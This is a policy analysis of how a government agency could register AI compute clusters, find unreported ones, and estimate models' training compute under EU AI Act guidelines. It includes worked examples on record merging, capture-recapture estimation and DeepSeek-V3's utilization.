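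This growth has made one of the figures in Koopmanschap and Barten's paper out of date. They cite Epoch AI's data as covering facilities with only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data covered 46% of the world's deployed computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because nobody knows the world total exactly, and the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. Still, Epoch AI's data clearly covers a much larger share than before.

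Ownership is easier to trace than location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to an owning company. They attribute another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. They describe these figures as chip counts, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so the totals may be in that unit.

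The ownership estimates come from company disclosures, earnings statements, analysts and press reports. Epoch AI says they don't show which country the chips are in. They also count rented chips as the cloud company's. A separate Epoch AI dataset, *AI Chip Users*, estimates how much computing the leading developers use.

The 3.36 million chips with other owners matter most for a low threshold. According to Epoch AI, this group includes smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories, which are the most likely owners of clusters with a few hundred H100s. If 1% of those chips were in clusters of 100, that would be 336 clusters.

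A register can also cover most of a country's computing power while missing most of its sites. Suppose a country has three sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each and 300 sites with 100 each. An agency that had found only the three large sites would have listed 91% of the country's capacity but 1% of its sites, so it should report both percentages. Epoch AI's 99 sites average about 160 megawatts of IT power, and its researchers acknowledge that many data centers below 100 megawatts may be missing.

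A study led by Harvard researchers started from a commercial directory instead. The data vendor Baxtel supplied 675 candidate sites, and the researchers confirmed 403 of them with satellite images and building maps, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. The median site had a capacity of 36 megawatts.

The number of sites was much more stable than the emissions estimates based on it. The preprint of *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) attributed more than 52 million tons of carbon dioxide to 403 sites, while Tom's Hardware gives 25.7 million tons for the same number of sites. An agency should therefore keep what it has observed, such as an address or an invoice, separate from what it has calculated.

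### Cloud regions and national compute

Cloud companies advertise where customers can rent chips, so researchers can count locations without anyone's permission. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed the cloud regions (groups of connected data centers around a city) of six large American and Chinese providers as of October 2023. They recorded which of five types of NVIDIA GPU each region offered and interviewed ten experts to interpret the results.

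They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the GPUs. Only nine offered H100s, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Britain had six regions, two with GPUs.

The study doesn't show which regions would belong on a register, because it has no chip counts. A region that offered only V100s, which NVIDIA launched in 2017, would need about 800 of them to reach 10^17 FLOP/s. The interviewees said some regions had very few GPUs, but none would give numbers, which cloud companies treat as highly confidential. The study also left out Google's TPU chips, smaller cloud companies and private clusters.

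The OECD has also worked on helping governments compare their computing resources. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that a 2023 OECD study found 32% of the supercomputers on the Top500 list in China, 25% in the United States and 21% in the EU. Most weren't designed for training AI models. The OECD's 2025 method for cloud availability is closer to the Oxford approach, since it is based on which accelerators customers can rent in each country's cloud regions.

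These methods indicate whether a country's researchers and companies can rent modern chips at home, but they don't provide the addresses and chip counts needed for a register. For an agency, the cloud region list is mainly a quick way to find out which large providers to contact. The agency can then ask each provider for the number of chips at every data center in the region.

### Chip registries and location-reporting laws

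A chip registry would record the location of every AI accelerator instead of every cluster. The seller would enter each chip's serial number and delivery address, and the owner would report any later move or sale. The agency could then find clusters by adding up the chips at each address. If the threshold fell, the agency could repeat the calculation without contacting new owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which include such a registry. They expect tracking new chips to remain workable even at low thresholds because the supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need.

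A country with no chip industry would have to start registering chips at import or first sale. Chips already in use would be missing from the chip registry until their owners registered them, so a cluster register would still be necessary for the first several years. Updating the chip registry would also take a lot of work, since it would need a new record whenever a technician replaced a faulty chip.

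The seven registries are only proposals. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Even if enacted, it wouldn't produce a list of domestic clusters, because it doesn't apply to chips that never leave the country.

American measures on domestic sites have instead focused on electricity. Federal regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to report users of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. According to the same report, Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 requiring the EIA to include computing sites in an existing survey, Form 861. The register would omit any site that uses less than 50 megawatts, which is about 375 times the power of the thirteen servers.

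### Merging three records of one site

Records of the same site often conflict, even when the site is well known. Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of each building at Abilene, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. It compared them and chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy.

Records can also conflict because chip names are ambiguous, and misreading a name can double or halve a cluster's estimated size. NVIDIA's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, and the GB200 NVL72 rack has 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. Epoch AI has found that industry counts of GB200 NVL72 chips usually refer to individual GPUs.

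Suppose an agency has three records, all invented here:

| Record | Site and date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor's sales list | Company A, 4 Mill Lane, delivered February 2026 | "36 × GB200" |
| Electrical permit | Company L, Unit 4, Mill Lane Business Park, January 2026 | 160 kW for IT equipment |
| Press release | Company A, city name only, May 2026 | "A 144-GPU AI cluster" |

The agency first has to decide whether these records describe the same site. The sales list and the permit have matching addresses and dates a month apart, and Company L is the landlord. The press release has the same company and city, and a search finds no other site there. The records probably belong together, but the agency should keep all three attached to the merged entry in case an official later needs to separate them. Merging two sites by mistake would be worse than listing one twice, because a duplicate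 only causes an extra letter, while a wrong merger removes a cluster from the list.

The sales list could mean 36 GPUs or 72. At 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, 36 GPUs would total 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, just under the threshold, and 72 would total 1.8 × 10^17, well over it. The permit helps to decide between them. Each GPU draws up to 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to allow for other computing equipment, which gives about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 36 GPUs would need 75 kilowatts, 72 would need 150, and 144 would need 301.

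A supply of 160 kilowatts fits 72 GPUs closely. It could also be a generous supply for 36, but it isn't enough for 144. The press release probably includes a second rack that Company A plans to buy. Averaging the three figures would give a number that no record supports, so the agency should enter its best reading and give the range:

| Field | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Unit 4, Mill Lane Business Park |
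| Operator and landlord | Company A (to confirm); Company L |
| Installed chips | 72 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in one GB200 rack; range 36 to 76 |
| Peak performance | 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits; range 0.9 to 1.9 × 10^17 |
| Planned chips | Possibly 72 more, date unknown |
| Certainty | About 85% likely to be above the threshold, by an official's judgement |
| Basis | Sales list for chip type, permit for the upper limit, press release for plans |
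| Status | Unconfirmed; letter sent to Company A |

The upper end of the range is the number of GPUs that 160 kilowatts could support. The 85% is a judgement, so the entry should include the reasons for it. Epoch AI's database similarly has a certainty field with a note beside it, and a field for possible duplicates.

If Company A installs the second rack, the agency should update this entry and keep the old figures with their dates. Epoch AI instead creates a new record, linked to the old one, when a cluster's performance grows by more than 20%. That suits research on trends, but a register needs one entry per site.

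The letter to Company A should include the draft entry and ask the company to send any corrections, along with a photograph of the rack's label or a copy of the invoice. The company can check a nearly complete form in a few minutes, and its reply would settle whether there are 36 GPUs or 72.

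## Searching for clusters nobody reported

After the first reporting deadline, the agency can compare the declarations it received with the draft list it compiled from sales records, permits and other files. Some clusters will be on the draft list but undeclared, and others will be missing from both. Most owners who didn't report probably aren't hiding anything. Many owners near the threshold have never dealt with a technology regulator, so it makes sense to look for owners who don't know the rule before searching for buildings that might house clusters.

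### Owners who don't know the rule

An owner can overlook its duty to report a cluster. A university may not realise thirteen servers in its physics building count as one. Two departments may have bought 60 H100s each for the same server room without anyone counting the total. A company that rents space may assume its landlord has already reported.

A letter can fix all of these. Suppose the draft lists 240 likely owners and 150 declare by the deadline. The agency writes to the other 90. If 50 then declare, 25 show that they are below the threshold and 15 don't answer, only those 15 need a phone call or a visit. The agency should enclose the draft entry and ask owners below the threshold for their chip count, since a company with 80 H100s may cross the threshold with its next order.

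Letters only reach owners the agency already suspects. To reach the rest, it needs help from organisations that deal with them:

- Trade bodies for universities, hospitals, cloud companies and data center landlords can explain the rule to their members in terms they recognise.
- Distributors can print the duty on every order form for accelerators, so that the buyer sees it on the day the duty begins.
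- Utilities can enclose a notice with the bills of business customers who draw more than about 100 kilowatts. They don't have to tell the agency anything about those customers, so this raises few privacy problems.

An owner who learns of the rule eight months late will hesitate to report if doing so leads to a fine. The agency should therefore waive penalties for late reports in the first year, at least for owners it hasn't already contacted. Scher and colleagues go further in their plan for an international agreement. They suggest that governments buy chips outright, or subsidise electricity for owners who move them into monitored facilities, and they rate such programmes as very useful for clusters of about 100 H100-equivalents. An agency that only needs to register clusters has no reason to buy the chips.

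### Cooling and power, from 100 megawatts down to 0.1

Some clusters will still be missing after the reminders, and the agency may want to search for them physically. In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a facility must be before an outside observer can't tell it from an ordinary building. A bigger cluster needs a bigger power supply and, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, bigger cooling equipment.

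| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Others with a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | As at 10 MW, on a much larger scale | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Large data centers, paper mills, chemical plants |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
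| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Mid-size businesses, in the millions in the United States |

The cooling equipment for a 10-megawatt cluster looks too big for the building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, but the operator needs cooling equipment that Koopmanschap and Barten say is only economic above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, and some of those have only a compact unit on the roof. A row of tall cooling towers beside a small building is therefore a good reason to look closer.

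The air-cooled chillers used at 1 megawatt are also common at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices. Buildings with central chillers make up 3% of American commercial buildings but 19% of the floor space. At 0.1 megawatts, the outdoor units look like the packaged air conditioning on 43% of commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures also show only the outside of a building.

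Electricity use also becomes less distinctive as clusters get smaller. A busy cluster draws nearly as much power at night as at noon, while most shops and offices use much less at night. A utility has few customers with a steady load of 10 megawatts, so an official could look into each one. Some will have nothing to do with AI, such as cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. At 1 megawatt, refrigeration and telephone equipment produce similar loads, and at 0.1 megawatts so do many businesses that run all night. A small cluster may not even have a steady load, because a research group may leave it idle at weekends.

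The number of similar buildings matters as much as the quality of the test. Suppose a test of electricity records flags 90% of clusters and wrongly flags 5% of other customers with a similar load. If a utility has 100 customers that each draw 10 megawatts, and ten of them have unreported clusters, the test will flag nine clusters and four or five other sites, so two out of three inspections would find a cluster. If the utility has 50,000 customers that each draw 0.1 megawatts, and 100 of them have unreported clusters, the same test will flag 90 clusters and about 2,500 other sites. Inspectors would make almost 29 visits for every cluster they found.

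Checking both cooling and electricity narrows the search, because a site that looks ordinary by one measure may stand out by the other. But a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents isn't distinctive by either measure, so combining them helps much less.

### How good the evidence is

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

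Four misses are too few to show how well such a program works on small sites. A program that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The smallest facilities in the sample were also several times larger than a cluster at the register's threshold, so the result doesn't directly measure performance at 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites in the sample or the rate at which the program mistook ordinary buildings for data centers. Whether an agency could practically use the program depends on the second figure.

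They acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis. A better-funded effort might find smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. A limit somewhere around 10 megawatts is still reasonable, because what is known about cooling equipment also supports it. At 0.1 megawatts, the evidence from cooling equipment is much stronger than Clymer's four misses.

The limit may even be optimistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) concludes that ordinary satellite pictures are "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". It covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and says even some of these may look too generic for an analyst to spot without knowing the location. It describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual.

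Part of this disagreement comes from the difference between recognising a site and searching for one. Clymer could score his program only on facilities whose identity and capacity somebody already knew. An agency would have to scan a whole country, where there are thousands of warehouses and factories for every large data center.

Successful searches usually start with a lead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the team found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi. The New York Times had reported data centers in the area, so the researchers looked through images of the county, noticed a large patch of cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They usually look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. But Amazon's standard buildings, which can each house tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious cooling equipment outside,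 so a program trained to look for fans could miss a very large site.

Once a domestic agency knows where a site is, it could use images to see whether the site is expanding. The Federation of American Scientists reports that photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis in April 2025, when the company had been offered permits for 15.

Searching a whole country this way would be expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. For a country of 200,000 square kilometres, one complete set of images would cost $3 million at the lowest price and $60 million at $300 per square kilometre. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, so a 12-metre container, which could house a threshold cluster, would cover about one pixel.

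Heat sensors may help find large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings whose temperature varies little throughout the day, because the chips run constantly. It cautions that satellites probably can't tell AI data centers from others. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can detect heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. That might reveal equipment at a large site, but 100 kilowatts of heat from one room in an office block would be much harder to attribute to AI chips.

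### What a government can do at home

Outside detection is dependable at the scale of ten thousand H100-equivalents, or about 10^19 FLOP/s, which is a hundred times the register's threshold of 10^17. With a threshold this low, the agency has to rely on declarations, sales records and people who know about a cluster, rather than on finding sites by their appearance.

Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for domestic searches. They give the following ratings, which are judgements, not test results:

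| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and other human sources | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
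| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No rating |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat useful | No rating | No rating |

Their plan would start with the largest clusters, allowing one day to register those above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000 and a hundred days for those above 100. This schedule assumes that governments believe they are preventing a catastrophe. An ordinary agency would be slower, but it has the same reason to start with the largest sites, because a few of them hold most of the chips.

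Much of the research on detection is about how one country could check another. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from methods that need its approval. A foreign observer without approval has to work mainly from a distance. A government searching its own territory can give itself legal access, which helps far more than a better satellite in finding a 0.1-megawatt cluster.

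Electricity records are nearly useless for discovering a small cluster but can locate one the agency already suspects. Suppose a distributor's records show that a company bought 104 H100s and had them delivered to a warehouse, and the company has four other addresses. At full load, the chips' servers would use about 3,200 kilowatt-hours a day. If only one of the four addresses shows an increase of roughly that size after the delivery, the agency knows where to send its letter. The law should let the agency request electricity records for named companies and dates, so that it doesn't have to collect every business's meter readings.

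Builders and suppliers also have useful records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' documents can help reveal an unknown site. For a small cluster, the best source may be the electrician who installed the new power supply or the firm that maintains the cooling. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest interviewing cooling technicians and hardware sellers.

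If letters and records leave a serious doubt, an inspector can settle the question in a morning by visiting the site to count the servers and read their labels. The agency needs a legal right of entry, and a court's permission if the owner refuses. Inspections can be very useful for clusters of 100 H100-equivalents, but they are a poor way to start the search because the agency must already have an address.

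Whistleblowers can supply that address. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists protecting them as one of four ways to verify AI developers' claims, and says that companies' own reports don't replace outside oversight. But a small site has few potential informants. If only three people know what is in a server room, their manager can easily guess which one contacted the agency.

People who report clusters therefore need legal protection as well as a promise of confidentiality. The law should prohibit employers from dismissing or suing someone for an honest report, and let staff go to the agency without telling the company first. It should also protect contractors, since an electrician may see twenty server rooms a year. The agency can avoid drawing attention to a tip by including the site in its next round of routine reminders. Most tips will be about owners who forgot to report, and they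 will respond to a reminder.

An owner who hides a cluster can make any of these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden facilities even as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Estimating how many are still missing

The agency can compare two lists of clusters to estimate how many it hasn't found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and then see what share of a second catch has marks.

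Suppose that 200 clusters are in the declarations, 150 are on a list compiled from sales records, and 120 are on both. The declarations include 120 of the 150 clusters on the sales list, or 80%. If they also include 80% of all clusters in the country, the total is 200 ÷ 0.8, or 250. The general formula is:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ number on both lists

| | On the sales list | Not on the sales list | Total |
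|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not declared | 30 | 20 (estimated) | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 250 |

Of the 50 undeclared clusters, the agency already has names for 30 and can write to their owners. The other 20 are on neither list. Chance alone could shift the estimated total by about 13 in either direction.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a cluster more likely to be on the other, which is rarely true here. A company with 5,000 chips has lawyers who know about the register, and it probably bought its servers from a major distributor. A laboratory that bought 104 second-hand chips may be on neither list. The overlap is then mostly big sites, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

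The same figures could come from a country with 350 clusters. Suppose 100 are large and appear on both lists. Of the 250 small ones, 100 are declared and 50 are on the sales list, including 20 that are on both. The lists still contain 200 and 150 clusters, with 120 in common, so the formula still gives 250. But 120 clusters are on neither list, six times as many as the agency thinks.

The agency can reduce this error by estimating large and small sites separately:

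- Large sites: 100 × 100 ÷ 100 = 100
- Small sites: 100 × 50 ÷ 20 = 250

Together these give the correct total of 350. The figure for small sites is much less certain because it depends on only 20 matches, so chance could shift it by about 70 in either direction. It will also be too low if some small owners are easier to find than others, as they surely are.

The agency could easily create a similar error itself. If it writes to everyone on the sales list and then counts the declarations, many clusters will be on both lists because of its letters. It should compare the sales list only with declarations that arrived before the letters went out.

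Poor matching makes the estimate too high instead. If 12 of the 120 shared clusters are listed under different company names and officials fail to match them, the overlap falls to 108 and the estimate rises from 250 to 278. Sales records that include dismantled clusters or clusters below the threshold also make the estimate too high. The agency should therefore check a sample of the unmatched entries before using the formula.

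Chip totals provide a separate check on the estimated number of clusters. If the estimate is 350 and owners have declared 200, the other 150 must contain at least 15,300 H100-equivalents. Suppose sales records show only 6,000 more H100-equivalents than owners have declared, enough for at most 58 clusters at the threshold. Then either the estimate is too high or many owners bought their chips second-hand or abroad. The agency can find out which by asking the next twenty late reporters where they got their chips.

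## Measuring the compute actually used

A register entry records a cluster's capacity, which stays the same however the owner uses it. Over a 30-day month, the thirteen servers from the sample entry would perform 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP if they trained a model the whole time at 40% of peak speed, or 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP if they ran a chatbot at 10%. They would perform none if engineers were still installing the software.

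### The two formulas

An official can estimate a model's training compute from the hardware used or from the model itself. Avellar and Grunewald calculate it from the hardware as chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization.

The model formula ignores the machines and counts the arithmetic that the model needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives both formulas in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain how developers can tell whether the AI Act's rules apply to them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) analyse the formulas in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

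The 6 comes from counting what a chip does with each parameter. A language model consists mostly of large grids of parameters. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running total, which is two FLOP. Inference needs nothing more. In training, the software then compares the model's prediction with the correct answer and works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes two calculations per parameter, and each is again a multiplication and an addition:

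| Stage | What the chip calculates | FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | The layer's output | 2 |
| Backward pass | How the error depends on the layer's inputs | 2 |
| Backward pass | How the error depends on the parameters | 2 |
| Total | | 6 |

The software updates the parameters once per step, after processing a large batch of tokens, so the update adds almost nothing to the total. A developer can also freeze some parameters and train only the rest. The software skips the last calculation in the table for frozen parameters, so each one requires four FLOP per token.

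The model formula leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the text. This compute grows with the length of the text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, but did about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. For this model, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

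The gap would be wider for a model that trained mainly on long texts. The European Commission offers the simple formula only for "large" models, which it defines as those with significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Even for an input of 131,000 tokens, that threshold is only about 11,000 parameters, so the definition excludes almost no models. An agency would do better to ask how long the training texts were.

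The inputs to the two formulas come from different people:

| Input | Formula | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Hardware | Operator, and the register |
| Hours of use | Hardware | Operator, in billing and scheduling records |
| Peak speed | Hardware | Anyone with the datasheet |
| Utilization | Hardware | Developer, in training logs |
| Parameters used per token | Model | Developer |
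| Training tokens | Model | Developer |

Developers often treat the last two as trade secrets, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula for regulation. The hardware formula also works for any training method, whereas the model formula needs adjusting for unusual ones. The weak point of the hardware formula is utilization, which an outsider usually has to guess.

### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

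In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek published almost every figure needed to calculate the model's training compute. The same calculation applies to the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 150 times as much compute.

| Input | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token |
| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion |
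| Cluster | 2,048 NVIDIA H800s |
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 chip-hours |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 chip-hours |
| Post-training | 5,000 chip-hours |

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only some of its parts. The model formula therefore needs the 37 billion active parameters:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An official who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times too high, and would wrongly conclude that the model had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

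DeepSeek's cost figures don't include utilization, but it can be calculated by rearranging the hardware formula. Dividing the pre-training compute by the 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds it took gives about 3.4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each chip. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in the formats used for AI. That speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so utilization was about 35%.

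DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak speed is twice as high. Utilization measured against that peak was 17%. The 35% and 17% figures describe the same amount of work, so either gives the right answer when multiplied by its own peak speed. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by 35% would double the result.

It is easy to make a smaller mistake by dividing by all 2,788,000 chip-hours. This gives a utilization of 33%, but the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training. The difference is minor here because the later stages were short. At the same speed per chip, they would add about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5%. The mistake could be serious for a model with a lot of post-training.

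DeepSeek's published figures are consistent with each other. It reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2,664,000 chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. On 2,048 chips, that is 54 days, consistent with its statement that pre-training took less than two months. But the figures all come from one company, so comparing them can reveal a mistake but not a careful lie. The match between the two formulas also proves nothing here, because the utilization figure was derived from the model formula.

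Somebody who knew only the chips and the pre-training hours would have to assume a utilization:

| Assumed utilization | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|
| 20% of the 16-bit peak | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 35% of the 16-bit peak | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50% of the 16-bit peak | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60% of the 16-bit peak | 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50% of the 8-bit peak | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60% of the 8-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

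The estimates differ by a factor of six, and the highest would put DeepSeek-V3 over the EU threshold.

### Finding the real utilization

Erben and colleagues, citing a 2022 source, give 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilization for training language models. Meta later reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, close to the 35% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures support the 40% assumed so far, but the last two come from large models from 2024, and a small research group with a hundred chips may achieve a different rate.

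The European Commission assumes 50% utilization in its examples, and at least one result looks doubtful. Its "Model H" has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100 GPU-hours, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the model formula, that much compute implies about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the highest count in the Commission's other examples. Real utilization was probably far below 50%, or the hours included work other than training the model. An agency would notice the discrepancy only if it tried both formulas.

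Readings from monitoring software can lead to overestimates of compute. NVIDIA's standard tools report "GPU utilization", the share of time in which the chip was running any program. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data can still show 95%. Using 95% in the hardware formula would put DeepSeek-V3's pre-training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the real amount. The European Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without saying which kind it means. Erben and colleagues correctly define utilization as the speed achieved divided by the peak speed.

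The agency can avoid the confusion by asking how many tokens the cluster processed per second. DeepSeek-V3's training averaged about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. Multiplying that by six and by the model's 37 billion active parameters gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. An official can divide this by the chip's peak performance to get the percentage used, without relying on monitoring software.

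Recomputation causes another error. During the forward pass, a chip produces intermediate results that it needs again in the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again. Doing this for the whole model adds a forward pass, which changes the 6 in the model formula to 8. A chip running at 40% of its peak would then do useful arithmetic at only 30% of its peak. The European Commission lets developers leave recomputation out, and those who do need to use the 30% figure.

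Hardware failures lower utilization less than their frequency might suggest. Erben and colleagues write that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour. The Llama 3 training run had a failure about every three hours, and these lowered its utilization by only about 1%.

### What counts as training compute

Even with perfect measurements, two developers could report different totals for the same work, because each has to decide what to count. The European Commission starts from the principle that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues use a narrower test, which counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the current state of that model.

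| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data that other models could also use | Count, including discarded data | Leave out |
| Generating synthetic data that is open to the public | Leave out | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a separate "teacher" model | Leave out | Usually leave out |
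| Building a mixture of experts from existing models | Add up the compute of all of them | Use the largest one |

**Synthetic data** is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. The European Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute used to generate all 100 samples counts, since the developer couldn't have picked the best ten without generating the rest.

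The choice of rule can change the total more than tenfold. Suppose a developer uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to write 5 trillion tokens, then trains a model with 10 billion parameters on the best 1 trillion. Writing the text takes 10^24 FLOP and the training takes 6 × 10^22. The developer would report 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's rule, but only 6 × 10^22 under the other. If the developer published the 5 trillion tokens, the Commission would no longer require it to count the compute used to write them, even though the trained model would be the same.

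Erben and colleagues leave out synthetic data generation because nobody can easily tell from a dataset which parts a model wrote, or which model wrote them. They acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating the attempts can take most of the compute. If a model with 10 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on a tenth of them, the attempts take 2 × 10^22 FLOP and the training takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer who applied the model formula to the training tokens alone would report less than a quarter of the total.

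AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is a more extreme case. Erben and colleagues report that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11 FLOP. They would count both, because the moves were useful only for training that model. The European Commission would presumably count such moves as private synthetic data.

Reinforcement learning is taking up a larger share of training compute. Post-training took only 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, the company's later reasoning model. The 0.2% may also be incomplete, because DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach DeepSeek-V3 to reason, and its cost table has no separate line for producing the teaching material.

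Leaving out **failed experiments** can make a developer's declaration much lower than its electricity bill suggests. DeepSeek's figure of 2,788,000 chip-hours, for example, excludes earlier research and experiments. If a company's experiments took as many hours as its final run, its cluster would have worked twice as long as an honest declaration implied. But the exclusion also gives a developer a reason to label part of its real training a failed experiment. The agency should therefore ask whether the developer started later training from parameters that an experiment produced, since the European Commission counts the training behind any parameters that a developer reuses.

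The two sets of rules can give very different totals for **combined models**. If a developer built a mixture of experts from ten models that had each taken 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 10^26 under one rule and 10^25 under the other. Erben and colleagues admit that their rule could let a developer hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

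**Mixed number formats** should not change the count. The European Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, whereas a register of capacity is better served by weighted ratings. Erben and colleagues agree with the Commission in their guidance, but elsewhere they suggest that the 6 in the model formula could fall to 0.16 for an experimental kind of model with 1-bit parameters. They base this number on the energy the chip saves, not on a count of operations. Using it would let a developer report 10^25 FLOP as about 2.6 × 10^23.

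### The error that the rules allow

The European Commission lets developers choose either formula, as long as they believe the result is accurate within 30% and document their assumptions. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. It might report in good faith that it was below the EU threshold when it was slightly above.

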